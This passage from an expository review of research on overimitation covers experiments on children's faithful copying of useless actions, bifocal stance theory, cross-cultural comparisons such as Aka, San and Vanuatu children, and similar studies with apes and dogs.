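Herrmann and colleagues proposed that one clue learners use to choose between the stances is seeing two people do exactly the same thing at the same time. People who merely share a goal start from different places and believe different things, so they would rarely make identical movements to reach it. When two people do move identically, a learner may infer that a norm prescribes the movements.

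The researchers tested this with 259 children aged 3 to 6, who watched films of people using a wooden mallet and a pegboard. Each person pushed the pegs up and down in a set order and tapped with the mallet partway through. The number of people varied, and before each film the experimenter told some children "She always does it this way" and others "She gets pegs up". The children then had a minute with the same objects and scored up to six points for matching the demonstration, mostly for doing things in the right order.

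Afterwards the experimenter asked the children whether they had done it the same way, and why. The table compares children who said "the same" and gave a conventional reason, such as having to do what she does, with those who said "different" and gave a personal reason, such as being free to do as they like.

| What the child watched | Average score out of 6 | Conventional reasons after "She gets pegs up" | Conventional reasons after "She always does it this way" |
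|---|---|---|---|
| One person, twice | 2.48 | 14% | 26% |
| Two people in turn, once each | 3.15 | 30% | 53% |
| Two people in unison, once | 3.89 | 39% | 69% |
| Two people in unison, twice | 3.96 | 33% | 56% |

Children copied most closely after watching two people act in unison, whether they saw this once or twice, so seeing more demonstrations does not fully explain the result. They also copied more after hearing "She always does it this way" (3.71) than "She gets pegs up" (3.10). In separate analyses of the four kinds of film, wording had a reliable effect only when a single person appeared. But its effect did not differ reliably between the films, so we can't conclude that unison makes wording irrelevant.

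The results fit the ritual stance, but they also fit other explanations. A learner with purely practical aims should also treat two people using the same roundabout method as evidence that it works. The children's explanations count against this practical reading, but only 124 of the 259 gave either of the two combinations in the table. "I have to do what she does" could also be about obeying one person. "She always does it this way" describes one woman's habit, which needn't be a convention, and the child learns from it that the manner is what matters. A child who got the pegs up in an order of her own would have lost points, even though she had done just what "She gets pegs up" described.

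Most importantly, the experiment did not measure the belief that defines the ritual stance. Nobody asked the children whether the tapping might have a physical reason that a cleverer person could explain.

### Objects that end where they began

Actions usually change something, so if everything is back in its place at the end, an onlooker may conclude that the action wasn't meant to produce a change. In *Task-specific effects of ostracism on imitative fidelity in early childhood*, Watson-Jones, Legare and colleagues (2014) used this return to the starting state as a cue to convention in an experiment with 96 children aged 3 to 6.

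In a film, a woman tapped a blue cube twice on a green peg, put it back and pressed her fists together. She did the same with an orange sphere and a red peg. In the version meant to look conventional, she then slid open the lid of a silver box with a purple piece, put the piece back and closed the box, so that everything ended where it began. In the version meant to look instrumental, she brought out a red pipe that had been out of sight, used it to open the lid, and shut the pipe inside the box. Neither version achieved anything useful, but putting the pipe away could look like a goal.

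Before this, each child saw a silent cartoon of moving pentagons. In one version, three pentagons kept moving away from a fourth that tried to join them, which was meant to make children think of exclusion. In the other, all four moved around together. If copying conventions is a way to secure one's place in a group, the reminder of exclusion should increase copying, especially of the conventional sequence.

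Children copied the conventional sequence, which ended where it began, more closely than the instrumental one (5.17 out of 7, against 3.56). They also copied more after the exclusion cartoon than after the friendly one (4.73 against 4.00). The cartoon's effect was predicted to be larger for the conventional sequence, but it was not reliably so (F = 0.09, where a value near zero gives no sign of a difference). The researchers emphasise that the cartoon had a significant effect in the conventional group and none in the instrumental group. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it sounds, since two effects of about the same size can fall on either side of the threshold for significance. Without a neutral cartoon for comparison, we also can't tell whether the exclusion scene raised copying or the friendly scene lowered it.

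The difference in copying between the two sequences also has a simpler explanation. When the pipe ends up in the box, a child can reproduce that result and ignore the rest. When everything goes back to its place, only the movements are left to reproduce, so she may copy them more closely without thinking of them as a custom.

The gesture with the fists raises another doubt. It was the most ritual-like part of the demonstration, because it involved no object and had no effect, yet only 5% of the children copied it. The researchers left it out of the score. Jagiello and colleagues suggest that the brightly coloured objects in experiments like this one may have drawn attention away from body movements, and they call for tests that make the two equally noticeable.

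A follow-up in 2016 gave children a more direct experience of exclusion, in a computer game where other players either threw them a ball or left them out. Children excluded by their own group copied a causally opaque action most closely, more closely than children included by their own group or excluded by another group. This is better evidence that a wish to belong affects copying. Jagiello and colleagues add that exclusion may simply upset children and make them try harder at whatever comes next, so they ask for control groups upset by something that isn't social.

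### Conventional wording and missing goals

The wording of a task is the easiest cue to manipulate. In their 2015 review *Imitation and Innovation*, Legare and Nielsen contrast phrases such as "Everyone always does it like this" with phrases that name an end state. In *Imitative flexibility and the development of cultural learning* (2015), Legare, Wen, Herrmann and Whitehouse found that children copied more closely when such cues pointed to a convention than when they pointed to a practical goal. Legare concluded that children adapt both their copying and their own inventions to the goal, according to UT Austin's *Selective Imitation Shows Children are Flexible Social Learners, Study Finds* (2015). Clegg and Legare found the same with the necklace task. Their *A cross cultural comparison of children's imitative flexibility* compares children in the United States and Vanuatu.

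Conventional wording affects what children teach as well as how well they remember what they saw. Legare and Nielsen describe an experiment in which children taught a task to another child. They passed on more of the procedure when they had learned it as a convention than when they had learned it as a practical task, although they could recall it equally well in both cases. Apparently they thought more of it was worth passing on. But the wording itself states or implies that how the task is done matters, so this evidence shows that children respond to being told about a convention, and is weaker evidence that they can recognise one unaided.

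Unnecessary actions performed after the goal has been reached can't help to bring it about, so they are a better test of that. Nielsen and colleagues found in 2015 that children copied such actions too. In 2018, Nielsen, Tomaselli and Kapitány found that children also copied more closely when an action had no obvious goal, which researchers call goal demotion. Zhao, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Children's distinct drive to reproduce costly rituals*, give the example of a person who hums while wiping a table, always from left to right and then up and down. The wiping has a clear purpose, but the pattern doesn't.

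Even infants seem to copy more closely when they can't see a goal. In an experiment by Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat with sound effects. The mouse ended up in a toy house for some infants and stayed on the mat for others. Twelve-month-olds reproduced the hopping and the sounds more accurately when there was no house. They probably copied whatever looked like the point of the action, which without a house was the movement itself. It seems unlikely that they took the hopping for a convention.

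The anthropologist Pierre Liénard and the psychologist Pascal Boyer proposed a similar explanation for rituals in general. An observer who sees someone clean a glass ordinarily attends to the cleaning, not to each turn of the cloth. If the cloth never touches the glass, she can't make sense of the action as cleaning, so she attends to the individual gestures instead, and then remembers and copies them more closely. This account doesn't assume that the observer has any belief about convention. Jagiello and colleagues accept that it describes part of what happens, but object that it doesn't explain why exclusion from a group should increase copying.

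### What a ritual does to an object

Adults can tell researchers what they think an action has done, so their judgements bear more directly on whether people see a physical reason for it. In *Adopting the ritual stance* (2015), Kapitány and Nielsen showed adults films of people handling objects in either an ordinary or a causally opaque way. The adults judged the objects handled in the opaque way to be more special and desirable, but did not think these objects had physically changed.

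This experiment provides some of the clearest evidence that people can see no physical effect in an action and still think it matters. It also shows that the action alone can influence how much people want something. But the adults rated objects and didn't copy anyone, so the experiment doesn't connect this attitude to overimitation. Zhao and colleagues cite later work by Kapitány and others suggesting that the social setting and the accompanying words are stronger signs of a ritual than the movements are.

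### Bifocal stance theory

Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse combine these findings into bifocal stance theory. The name compares the two stances to bifocal glasses, with the distance lens for the end that an action serves and the close-up lens for the details of how someone performs it. The theory is meant to explain how human culture can be inventive in its tools while staying conservative in its ceremonies.

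In this theory, the ritual stance leads a learner to attend to details such as the order of the steps and to expect social rewards for copying them. The instrumental stance leads her to attend to the outcome and to expect practical rewards. She therefore copies more faithfully when she takes the ritual stance, and is freer to change the method, and perhaps improve it, when she takes the instrumental stance. Jagiello and colleagues lay out the cases roughly as follows.

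| Does the action have a visible goal? | Does the learner think that a physical explanation exists? | Stance | How she copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Ritual | Closely |
| Yes | Yes, and she can see it | Instrumental | Loosely, with room to improve |
| Yes | Yes, but she doesn't know it | Instrumental | Everything at first, with corrections later |
| Yes | No, as with much magic | Mostly ritual | Closely |

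Jagiello and colleagues also argue from history that people don't copy only to get results. If they did, each generation would drop steps that contributed nothing, and practices that didn't work would die out. Many such practices have lasted for centuries, so people must have another reason to preserve them, which Jagiello and colleagues think is affiliation. An arbitrary procedure is a good badge of membership because nobody would arrive at it by trying to be efficient.

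The argument depends on people being able to tell what works, and the cassava example shows that they often can't. A rain ceremony is hard to test too, since rain always comes eventually. Ineffective practices could therefore survive for a long time among people with entirely practical aims. The argument is stronger for steps that nobody believes are effective, such as the direction in which guests pass the port.

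Jagiello and colleagues describe the difference in copying as one of degree. People keep to a technique once it has proved reliable, and some rituals, such as the spirit play of Congolese foragers, encourage improvisation. Most activities mix the stances. Edmund Leach, an anthropologist who worked in highland Burma, described Kachin gardening as combining work that the plants needed with "aesthetic frills" that marked the gardener as a Kachin.

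These concessions are reasonable, but they make it harder to infer the stance from how closely someone copies. The philosophers Rachael Brown and Ross Pain argue in a commentary that learners should copy most closely when a practical task is complicated, requires precision and is dangerous to get wrong. In their reply to commentators, *Bifocal Stance Theory*, Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse answer that people may learn even a method of detoxifying food through the ritual stance if enough cues suggest that the method is a convention. That may be so, but if close copying of a practical procedure can count as the ritual stance, researchers need some other sign of the stance before they can test what it does.

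Overimitation is hard to place in the table. A child who watches someone tap a clear box and then open it sees a goal, a step that serves it and a step that doesn't. Jagiello and colleagues discuss a similar case with Fong, Nielsen and Legare, who also work on the ritual stance, in which someone twirls a stick and then uses it to reach an object. As Jagiello and colleagues understand them, Fong and colleagues regard the twirl as arbitrary but the sequence as causally transparent, because it has an obvious goal. Jagiello and colleagues reply that learners don't always judge a sequence as a whole, and that a sequence with a goal can still contain an action that has no physical reason. This reply fits overimitation better, but it means the theory has to apply to single steps, so the table can't be used on its own to predict which stance a learner will take.

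The theory also leaves open whether learners choose a stance deliberately. A boy who sees a woman cross herself in church might ask himself what the gesture is for and whether he should make it. Or he might have learned that copying such gestures pleases people, and copy it automatically. Jagiello and colleagues expect the automatic process to develop first in childhood. They propose comparing people's stated reasons for copying with the cues that actually affected it, since a poor match would suggest that people came up with the reasons afterwards. If they did, the explanations children gave in the experiments above are weaker evidence than they seem.

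The automatic version offers an explanation for one puzzle about affiliation, why children copy strangers who can't see them. If copying odd actions has usually brought approval, it may become a habit that persists without approval. But an affiliative motive that operates even when there is nobody to please is very difficult to distinguish from the absence of one.

### Does close copying last?

Legare and Nielsen predict that people learning a practical skill will copy closely at first and experiment as they gain experience, while people learning a convention will keep copying closely. Zhao and colleagues tested this, and also asked whether children would copy a ritual-like procedure when doing so meant giving up something they wanted.

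In one experiment, 93 children aged 4 to 6 at a museum could win stickers by filling a transparent tube with black and white tokens. Each child had three one-minute turns and could win up to four stickers per turn. For one group, the experimenter first laid tokens on the floor in three identical diamond patterns, alternating the colours and naming each one, before putting them in the tube. This took so long that she won only one sticker. For another group, she put the tokens straight into the tube, but so slowly that she again won only one. A third group saw no demonstration.

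Children who had seen the patterns copied 57% of the scored actions and won 5.9 of 12 possible stickers. Those who had seen the slow method copied 32% and won 10.1, about the same as the children who had seen nothing (10.4). Losing nearly half the stickers is more serious than losing a race to a puppet, so this is good evidence that children will give up rewards to perform a useless procedure.

It is less clear that the children paid because the procedure resembled a ritual. Laying out patterns adds something to do, whereas moving slowly only changes how they do what the task already requires, and children may find patterns more fun. The experimenter had also said she would show them how to play the game, which could have made the patterns seem like part of the rules.

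The prediction about time failed. Children who had seen the patterns copied 66% of the actions on their first turn, 56% on the second and 48% on the third. Copying of the slow method also fell, from 46% to 23%, and the two declines did not differ reliably. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some children gave up the ritual to serve their own interests, or thought that doing it once was enough. They reject the explanation that children copied everything and then refined it, because those who saw the slow method copied little even at first. This argument isn't decisive, since children could see at once that there was no need to move slowly but had more to wonder about with the patterns.

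In an earlier experiment, reported in *Preschool children's learning proclivities* (Wilks, Kapitány and Nielsen, 2016), preschoolers saw one person succeed at a task by a practical method and a member of a group fail at it. They copied the group member more when the failed action was causally opaque than when it was transparent, so children may not see an opaque failure as a failure. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that the group member had her group standing behind her, so the experiment can't separate the appeal of a ritual from that of a majority.

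### Magic as technique

People often perform rituals to get something, such as rain or a cure, and Jagiello and colleagues call these rituals quasi-instrumental. According to the theory, nobody expects a physical explanation of why one spell works and another doesn't, even though the goal is practical. Performers mostly learn the procedure through the ritual stance, and it survives because it binds them together, whatever they say it is for.

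Hong objects in *The ritual stance does not apply to magic in general* that practitioners see most magic as a means to an end. Scholars in ancient China theorized about how particular acts brought rain, and officials tried different methods to see which worked. A town might close its southern gates and open its northern ones, following the theory of yin and yang. Hong compares this with how engineers use their understanding of a problem to design solutions. In an earlier version of this dispute, the anthropologist James Frazer explained magic as mistaken technique and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected that explanation.

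Hong adds that the townspeople didn't need to know the theory, because they could leave it to experts, as most people today leave the workings of a TV remote to engineers. He also doubts that involving spirits makes an action opaque. Asking a god for rain is much like asking a powerful neighbour for a favour, and worshippers have pleaded with gods, bribed them and threatened them. They have also changed the details when necessary, such as which animal they sacrificed.

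The point about experts is central to the distinction between unknown and absent reasons. A townsman who closes the gates without understanding why, but believes a scholar could explain it, is like the passenger watching the gear stick. He takes the instrumental stance, even though he copies the procedure exactly and an outsider would call it a ritual.

In their reply, Jagiello and colleagues say that a few examples can't establish how most people see magic most of the time, which would take systematic counting. They add that, under their theory, one person can see a rain ceremony as a technique while another sees it as a ritual. The request for counting is fair, and Hong's best evidence comes from scholars, who may not have thought as ordinary people did. But the rest of the reply concedes a lot, because if people can see magic either way, the theory predicts nothing about a particular rite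 until someone has found out how its practitioners understand it. The claim that magic mostly belongs with the ritual stance also needs the same counting as Hong's claim.

An experiment by Legare and Souza (2012) gives Hong some support. They asked people in Brazil about *simpatias*, ritual recipes for problems from asthma to infidelity, and varied the details. People judged the recipes more effective when they had more steps and when they called for repeating a procedure. We similarly expect a full course of tablets to do more than a single tablet. So people seem to apply ordinary ideas about causes even to procedures whose workings they can't explain.

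This doesn't show that they think a physical explanation exists. They may think that effort impresses a saint, which is a causal idea but not a mechanical one. Asking people how well something works also invites them to think about it practically, even if they otherwise wouldn't. Still, the result suggests that people can see an action as both a convention and a means to an end, which makes it doubtful that they treat a step as a custom because they find no physical reason for it.

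### Relationships and norms

Other critics accept that people look for social reasons but disagree about which ones. Thomas, Radkani and Hung propose a "relationship stance", in which actions without a practical purpose communicate something about a relationship, such as respect through a bow or closeness through a kiss. They argue that such gestures are too widespread to be good markers of a particular group. Jagiello and colleagues reply that kissing varies between societies, some of which don't kiss at all, and that people use these differences to tell groups apart. They add that their theory is about copying, and that a person who receives a bow isn't expected to copy it.

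This reply narrows the theory more than it answers the objection. A child learning to bow must copy the movement exactly, but she must also learn whom to bow to, and that her grandfather need not bow back. A learner who looked only for what members of her group do would miss this. The relationship stance may explain little about tapping a plastic box, where no relationship is on display, but it seems a necessary addition for many real customs.

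Hoehl and colleagues make a more basic challenge. They treat the ritual stance as a case of the parsing that Keupp and colleagues described, in which the child takes the useless step to be part of the activity. If they are right, a child can reach the same conclusion without settling whether the step has a physical reason. She may know that washing her hands removes germs and still regard it as the proper way to begin a meal, and object when her brother doesn't do it. The absence of a physical reason also isn't enough to make an action a norm, because people do pointless things by accident, for fun or out of habit.

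An experiment could separate the two views by holding the norm constant and varying what children are told about the action's effect. An adult would tell every child that people always tap the box first, then tell some that the tapping does something only grown-ups understand and others that it does nothing. If copying depends on finding no physical reason for the tapping, the second group should copy more faithfully and for longer. If children only need to know that tapping is part of the activity, both groups should behave alike. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.

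Norm parsing is also incomplete. It explains how a child could come to see the tapping as required, but not why she would care more about doing what is required after her own group has excluded her from a game. If that result holds up, a full explanation will need to include her wish to belong as well as her understanding of the rule.

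## Overimitation across cultures, ages and species

Most of the children described so far grew up in Europe, North America or Australia, and most had been to a nursery or school. They may copy because of how adults in these places teach them, which would make overimitation a local habit. Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010) proposed instead that it may be a universal human trait and an adaptation on which human culture depends.

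Calling overimitation "universal" could mean that some children overimitate in every society, that children everywhere do so to the same degree, or that they do so for the same reason. If only a third of the children in some village copied useless steps, overimitation would exist there but be less common than in Edinburgh. Even if two societies had equal rates, children might copy out of obedience in one and playfulness in the other.

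### The Kalahari and Brisbane

Nielsen and Tomaselli tested 32 children aged 2 to 6, half from Brisbane and half from San communities in the Kalahari Desert, in South Africa and Botswana. San parents seldom teach their children how to use objects. A father, for example, leaves his son to learn to shoot a bow by watching and practising. Nielsen and Tomaselli therefore expected the San children to copy less.

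The children received three boxes, each with a stick or a mallet. Half the children first watched a demonstrator do something useless with the tool, such as moving the stick in circles on the lid, and then use it to open the box, which would have been easier by hand. Among these, the Brisbane children copied the useless action on an average of 2.50 of the three boxes and the San children on 2.88. Children who saw no demonstration averaged 0.13. Only 16 children saw a demonstration, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the cultures, but the San children showed no sign of copying less.

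The boxes were opaque, so most of these children were not overimitating in the strict sense. Better evidence that overimitation occurs outside Western cities comes from a second experiment, with 62 San children aged 2 to 13 near Kimberley in South Africa. Some of them could explore the boxes before any demonstration, and ten worked out how to open all three by hand. All ten then copied every useless action they were shown, even though they already knew the boxes opened without it.

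### The Aka and the Ngandu

Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, doubted that the San children could represent hunter-gatherers. San communities had lived beside and within Western society for decades and had some access to schools. The same was true of the communities of the Aboriginal Australian children whom Nielsen and others tested later. Those children also copied about as much as children in Brisbane.

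Berl and Hewlett went instead to the rainforest in the south of the Central African Republic. The Aka there live by hunting and gathering and move camp several times a year. None of the Aka children or adults who took part in the study had ever been to school. Their neighbours, the Ngandu, are farmers who have had a primary school for at least 40 years and put more weight than the Aka on respect for elders and people of high status.

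The researchers used a transparent box like Horner and Whiten's. A man from the participant's own community tapped both sides of it, slid open a door on top and tapped the barrier underneath, none of which helped. Then he opened the front door and took out a piece of bubble gum. The table shows how many of the participants who got the gum themselves copied none of the useless steps.

| | Number who saw the demonstration | Got the gum without copying a useless step |
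|---|---|---|
| Aka children, 4 to 7 | 19 | 60% |
| Ngandu children, 4 to 7 | 20 | 15% |
| Aka adults | 10 | 11% |

In two British studies with similar boxes, none of the 3- to 5-year-olds emulated. Differences in scoring are unlikely to explain the gap between the British and Aka children. The British researchers classed children by their main approach, whereas Berl and Hewlett counted a child as imitating if she copied even one useless action, which made it harder for an Aka child to count as an emulator.

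The samples are small, though. The percentages for the children come from nine of 15 Aka and two of 13 Ngandu. Useless actions made up a smaller share of what the Aka children did with the box, but the Aka children did not perform reliably fewer of them than the Ngandu children. The baseline also rests on little data, because only four of the nine Aka children who saw no demonstration touched the box.

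Six of the 15 Aka children copied at least one useless step, so overimitation seems to exist even among the Aka. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that children everywhere overimitate to the same degree.

Berl and Hewlett offer several explanations. The Aka value equality and personal autonomy, so a child may feel free to ignore an adult's way of doing things. Aka children also mostly handle objects whose workings they can see, unlike children who grow up with remote controls. Berl and Hewlett think schooling may be the most powerful explanation, because they believe it changes how children learn to learn. But the Aka adults had never been to school, and nearly all of them copied. Schooling may make overimitation start earlier, as it perhaps did among the Ngandu, but people evidently also develop it without school.

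### How much children copy

Stengelin, Hepach and Haun (2020) compared children in a German city with Hai||om children, who come from a recent hunter-gatherer population in Namibia. About the same proportion of each group copied at least one useless action. But the German children who copied did so more persistently from one task to the next, while the Hai||om children tended to copy only when the task involved a tool. They concluded that culture may affect the degree of overimitation but not its kind.

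This could explain some of the disagreement between earlier results. The useless actions in Nielsen and Tomaselli's study all involved a stick or a mallet, so they may have tested San children on the kind of task where the Hai||om children copied too. It doesn't explain the results for the Aka children, whose demonstrator also used a tool.

Children in small rural communities do not always copy less than children in cities. In a study by Fong and colleagues (2021), 4- to 6-year-olds from a rural indigenous community in Malaysia copied tool use more closely than children from Malaysian and Australian cities. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review of research on foraging societies, describes the overimitation results from these societies as more mixed than those from Western samples.

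Nielsen, Grant and Tomaselli (2022), in *The cost–benefit trade-off in young children's overimitation behaviour*, asked whether children would still copy if copying put them at a disadvantage. They tested 108 children aged 3 to 6 in an Australian city and in San communities in South Africa. They analysed the results of 87 (48 Australian and 39 San), leaving out most of the others because they were too shy.

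The apparatus was a pair of boxes with a sliding rod between them that could lock only one lid at a time. The adult tapped a cube three times on a lid, which did nothing. She then used a stick to push the rod so that it locked one box, and opened the other. She put two toys into the locked box and one into the box she had opened. A child who copied her exactly got one toy, while a child who pushed the rod the other way could get two. Each child had two turns and could win up to four toys.

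Children who had seen the tapping tapped 5.5 times on average over the two turns, close to the six taps they had watched. The San children averaged 5.1 and the Australians 5.8. Children who had seen the adult push the rod without tapping, or who had seen no demonstration, hardly tapped. Both the children who had seen the tapping and those who had seen only the rod push won about 2.2 toys. Those who had seen no demonstration won 1.6, which was not reliably fewer. Nielsen and colleagues concluded that overimitation was less of a disadvantage than researchers had assumed.

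The experiment doesn't quite test that, because the tapping took only a few seconds and had no effect on the toys. Children lost a toy by pushing the rod in the direction they had seen, which was a useful action because it released a lid. Children who had watched closely enough to understand the rod could have won all four toys. The result does add to the evidence that San and urban Australian children copy useless steps at similar rates, this time on an apparatus where they could follow what the rod did.

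### Why children copy in Vanuatu and the United States

Groups of children can copy at equal rates for different reasons. Clegg and Legare looked for such differences in *A cross cultural comparison of children's imitative flexibility*, using their necklace task with 85 children from a university city in the American Southwest and 57 on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, all about 6 to 8 years old. The adult introduced the task either by naming the goal or by describing a convention, then stretched the string and touched each of three beads to her forehead before threading it.

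| | "I am going to make a necklace" | "Everyone always does it like this" |
|---|---|---|
| United States, average score out of 5 | 2.19 | 3.45 |
| Vanuatu, average score out of 5 | 2.79 | 3.46 |
| United States, touched all three beads to forehead | 16% | 67% |
| Vanuatu, touched all three beads to forehead | 66% | 71% |

In both countries, children copied more closely after hearing about a convention. The overall scores give only weak evidence of a cultural difference, because the effect of the wording did not differ reliably between the countries. But these scores include points for things like using the right pattern of beads. The forehead touches are a clearer case of a useless step, and the difference was reliable for them. Most American children left them out unless an adult had said that everyone does it this way, whereas most children on Tanna included them whatever the adult said.

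Clegg and Legare suggest that children on Tanna face stronger expectations to conform. In earlier research, caregivers there judged a child who copied the necklace sequence closely to be more intelligent and better behaved. American caregivers were more likely to favour the child who departed from it, often because they thought she was being creative. Alternatively, children on Tanna may have treated any one-to-one demonstration by an adult as something to follow exactly, because they seldom get such attention. The two groups copied the touches at nearly the same rate after the conventional wording, but only the American children seem to have needed that wording to copy them so often.

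Some influences appear to be shared across cultures. For instance, an adult's presence increased copying in all three Namibian and German groups that Stengelin and colleagues had tested earlier. But researchers have not yet run the experiments that best separate the motives, such as those with the protesting puppet, in enough societies to know whether children everywhere copy for the same mix of reasons.

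### Memory, strangers and teachers

Some of the differences between cultures may come from the tests. A child who leaves out a useless step may have realised that it does nothing or may have forgotten it, and most scoring systems count both as emulation. In an experiment described in *Optimizing imitation* (Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), children who had to wait before their turn remembered fewer actions and were most likely to drop the one least connected with the goal. In another experiment, 3- and 4-year-olds touched pictures on a screen in a set order, and they copied a pointless double tap more often when there were two pictures than when there were three.

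The Aka and Ngandu children had to remember six actions, four of them useless, so the Aka result could partly reflect how well children remember a long sequence from an unfamiliar kind of lesson. However, the Ngandu children saw the same sequence and mostly copied it. Stengelin, Hepach and Haun kept the demands on attention and memory low because of this concern.

A second worry is that children may treat foreign experimenters differently. Nielsen and Tomaselli tested this near Kimberley by having a visitor demonstrate to half of the children and a member of their own community to the rest. The children copied both equally, on an average of about 2.8 of the three boxes. Berl and Hewlett, however, first trained a Ngandu man to demonstrate to the Aka, but many Aka children, especially girls, declined to take part out of deference to him, so an Aka man replaced him. The Ngandu man lived nearby,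 so his higher standing seems to have mattered more than how foreign he was.

Societies also differ in whom children regard as teachers. Marin and colleagues point out that most demonstrators in these experiments are unfamiliar adults. In many communities, children learn from a wider range of people. In Mexican and Central American families in the United States, for example, older siblings and grandparents often help with homework and pass on customs. If children in one society are used to lessons from strangers and children in another are not, the same demonstration is a different test for each group. Researchers also seldom report how the experimenter got to know the children beforehand, which makes studies harder to compare.

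Marin and colleagues also object to the scoring, because most researchers record whether a child performed an action but ignore how precisely, how often or in what order. These details can matter a great deal in real customs, as the depth of a bow does in Japan. Two groups with the same score might therefore differ in how exactly they copy, and a group that looks less faithful on a puzzle box might be very exact about prayer.

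### Boys and girls

Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, set out to compare cultures and found a difference between the sexes. They gave 208 children aged 5 to 12, from a French city and from a town and village in rural Serbia, a pipe cleaner, a piece of string and a jar with a prize in a small bucket at the bottom. Only 67 thought of bending the pipe cleaner into a hook. Of the rest, 80 watched an adult loop the string around the jar, which did nothing, and then make a hook.

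Twenty-two of these 80 children copied the loop, 17 of the 38 boys and five of the 42 girls. This gap between boys and girls appeared in both countries. French and Serbian children did not differ reliably. Frick and colleagues suggest that boys pay more attention to the objects around them as possible tools, and so were more likely to pick up the string.

They hadn't predicted this result and knew of no earlier study with a clear difference of this kind. Speidel and colleagues found no effect of gender in any of three experiments, and Berl and Hewlett found none among the Aka or Ngandu. In *Imitation fidelity increases with age in boys, but not in girls*, Barbarroja, Ordin and colleagues (2024) tested 87 Spanish children aged 3 to 6 on an opaque and then a transparent apparatus. Copying rose with age only in boys, which they put down to girls already copying closely when they were younger.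 If anything, that is the opposite of what Frick and colleagues found, though the children in that study were older.

The low rate of copying in the hook task may be relevant to the sex difference. The adult had asked the children to get the prize out, and the useless step involved a different object from the useful one, both of which tend to reduce copying. The sex difference may appear only when the useless step requires picking up a separate object, and there is little reason yet to treat it as a general feature of overimitation.

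### From toddlers to adults

Rizvanović and colleagues say that this kind of faithful copying begins between 18 months and 3 years and increases through childhood into adulthood. Part of the increase may be due to memory, because useless steps make a demonstration longer and therefore harder for a young child to remember.

Speidel and colleagues tested this with a transparent puzzle box. In one version, the box was locked and the child had to perform two steps before she could open it. In the other, they removed the lock, so the demonstration was just as long but the first two steps did nothing. They showed films of these demonstrations to children aged about 2 to 5, with 145 children in the locked-box experiment and 91 in the unlocked-box experiment.

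The older children copied more than the younger ones in both versions, which suggests that overimitation increases with age partly because children can take in and reproduce more of any sequence. The younger children also tended to try more methods of their own on the unlocked box. Speidel and colleagues think this was because they had forgotten what they saw, not because they understood the box better. But the researchers did not measure memory directly, and they tested the two versions on different children several years apart.

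Memory is a less likely explanation for differences between older children and adults. McGuigan, Makinson and Whiten (2011) found that adults copied useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers did. In *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans...*, McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012) showed 84 adults two demonstrations with a puzzle box. Those who saw two women perform five useless actions copied 3.7 of them on average, whether or not the women stayed in the room. Those who saw one woman perform the useless actions and another go straight to the reward copied only 1.0.

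Another 31 adults saw three wasteful demonstrations and one efficient one, and copied an average of 2.8 useless actions. Then an experimenter pointed to a second box, said it was for the next participant, and asked them to check that the reward was inside. This time they performed almost no useless actions (an average of 0.5 in one group and 0.1 in the other). McGuigan and colleagues concluded that adults overimitate to conform to what most people do. But the experimenter had also given these adults a goal, and all of them, unlike the visitors to Edinburgh Zoo, had already seen the quick way to reach it.

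The zoo study by Whiten and colleagues also qualifies the age trend, because it found the same pattern in children and adults. But its scoring was too coarse to detect any tendency of adults to copy the exact number of pokes.

The age trend also varies between populations. San children over 5 copied slightly more than younger ones. In Yasawa, Fiji, copying rose through childhood and then levelled off, but the same test showed a different pattern in Huatasani, Peru. Aka adults copied far more than Aka children. Berl and Hewlett, who ran the Aka study, found no effect of age among the children and tested nobody between 7 and 20, so their data show only that the change comes somewhere between those ages, although Frick and colleagues and Barbarroja and colleagues both cite the study as showing that it comes at about 7.

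### Apes

Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless step once they could see inside the box. Nielsen and Susianto (2010) found no overimitation in captive orangutans, and Clay and Tennie (2018) found none in bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, all three species go straight to the goal and leave out whatever they recognise as irrelevant. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review, disputes several other supposed differences between apes and humans but accepts that evidence of apes copying visibly useless actions "is currently lacking".

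The bonobo results strengthen the case that overimitation arose in humans after our line split from that of the other apes, since neither chimpanzees nor bonobos, our closest relatives, seem to do it. But apes in these experiments often watch a human, which may affect whether they copy. Berl and Hewlett recommend using demonstrators of the animal's own species, and their difficulty with the Ngandu demonstrator shows how much it can matter who demonstrates, even among people.

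A difference between humans and apes also can't show what overimitation is for. Many theorists hold that it sustains culture by letting children learn customs and techniques whose reasons they can't see. The Aka are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this idea. Their children learn most of their skills by watching, imitating and joining in, and they become competent adults in a society with complex rituals. Yet most of the 4- to 7-year-olds who solved the puzzle box copied none of the unnecessary actions. Perhaps Aka children copy rituals more faithfully than they copy actions on a box. Or perhaps faithful copying matters mainly later, when people learn more complicated skills and ceremonies, as Berl and Hewlett suggest.

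### Dogs

Dogs sometimes copy their caregiver's useless actions, and earlier studies found that they copied their caregiver more than a stranger. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, tested 81 family dogs in Vienna to find out whether dogs do this because they misunderstand the task. The caregiver got down on all fours, stepped into a low open box, pushed the lid off a bucket with their nose to show a ball inside, and stepped into the box again. Stepping into the box was not needed to get the ball.

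Twenty-five of the dogs had already learned, with encouragement, to open the bucket and step into the boxes, so they could know that the boxes produced nothing. Another 28 had only walked past these objects. A control group of 28 never saw the demonstration. Each dog had four one-minute turns, and the researchers scored its interest in the useless box before and after it got the ball.

Experienced and inexperienced dogs responded to the box equally often, on about 38% of opportunities, compared with 21% for the control group. But inexperienced dogs did so more before they got the ball, and experienced dogs were more likely than inexperienced ones to do so afterwards. Mackie and Huber conclude that inexperienced dogs partly misunderstood the task, while experienced dogs had a second, social goal, since the box was no use to a dog that already had its ball.

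These responses were mostly weak. The score included dogs that only walked up to the box and looked at it. Dogs stepped into the box with all four paws, as the caregiver had, on nine of 200 opportunities in the experienced group, seven of 224 in the inexperienced group and five of 224 in the control group. The demonstration may therefore have drawn the dogs' attention to the box more than it led them to copy the action.

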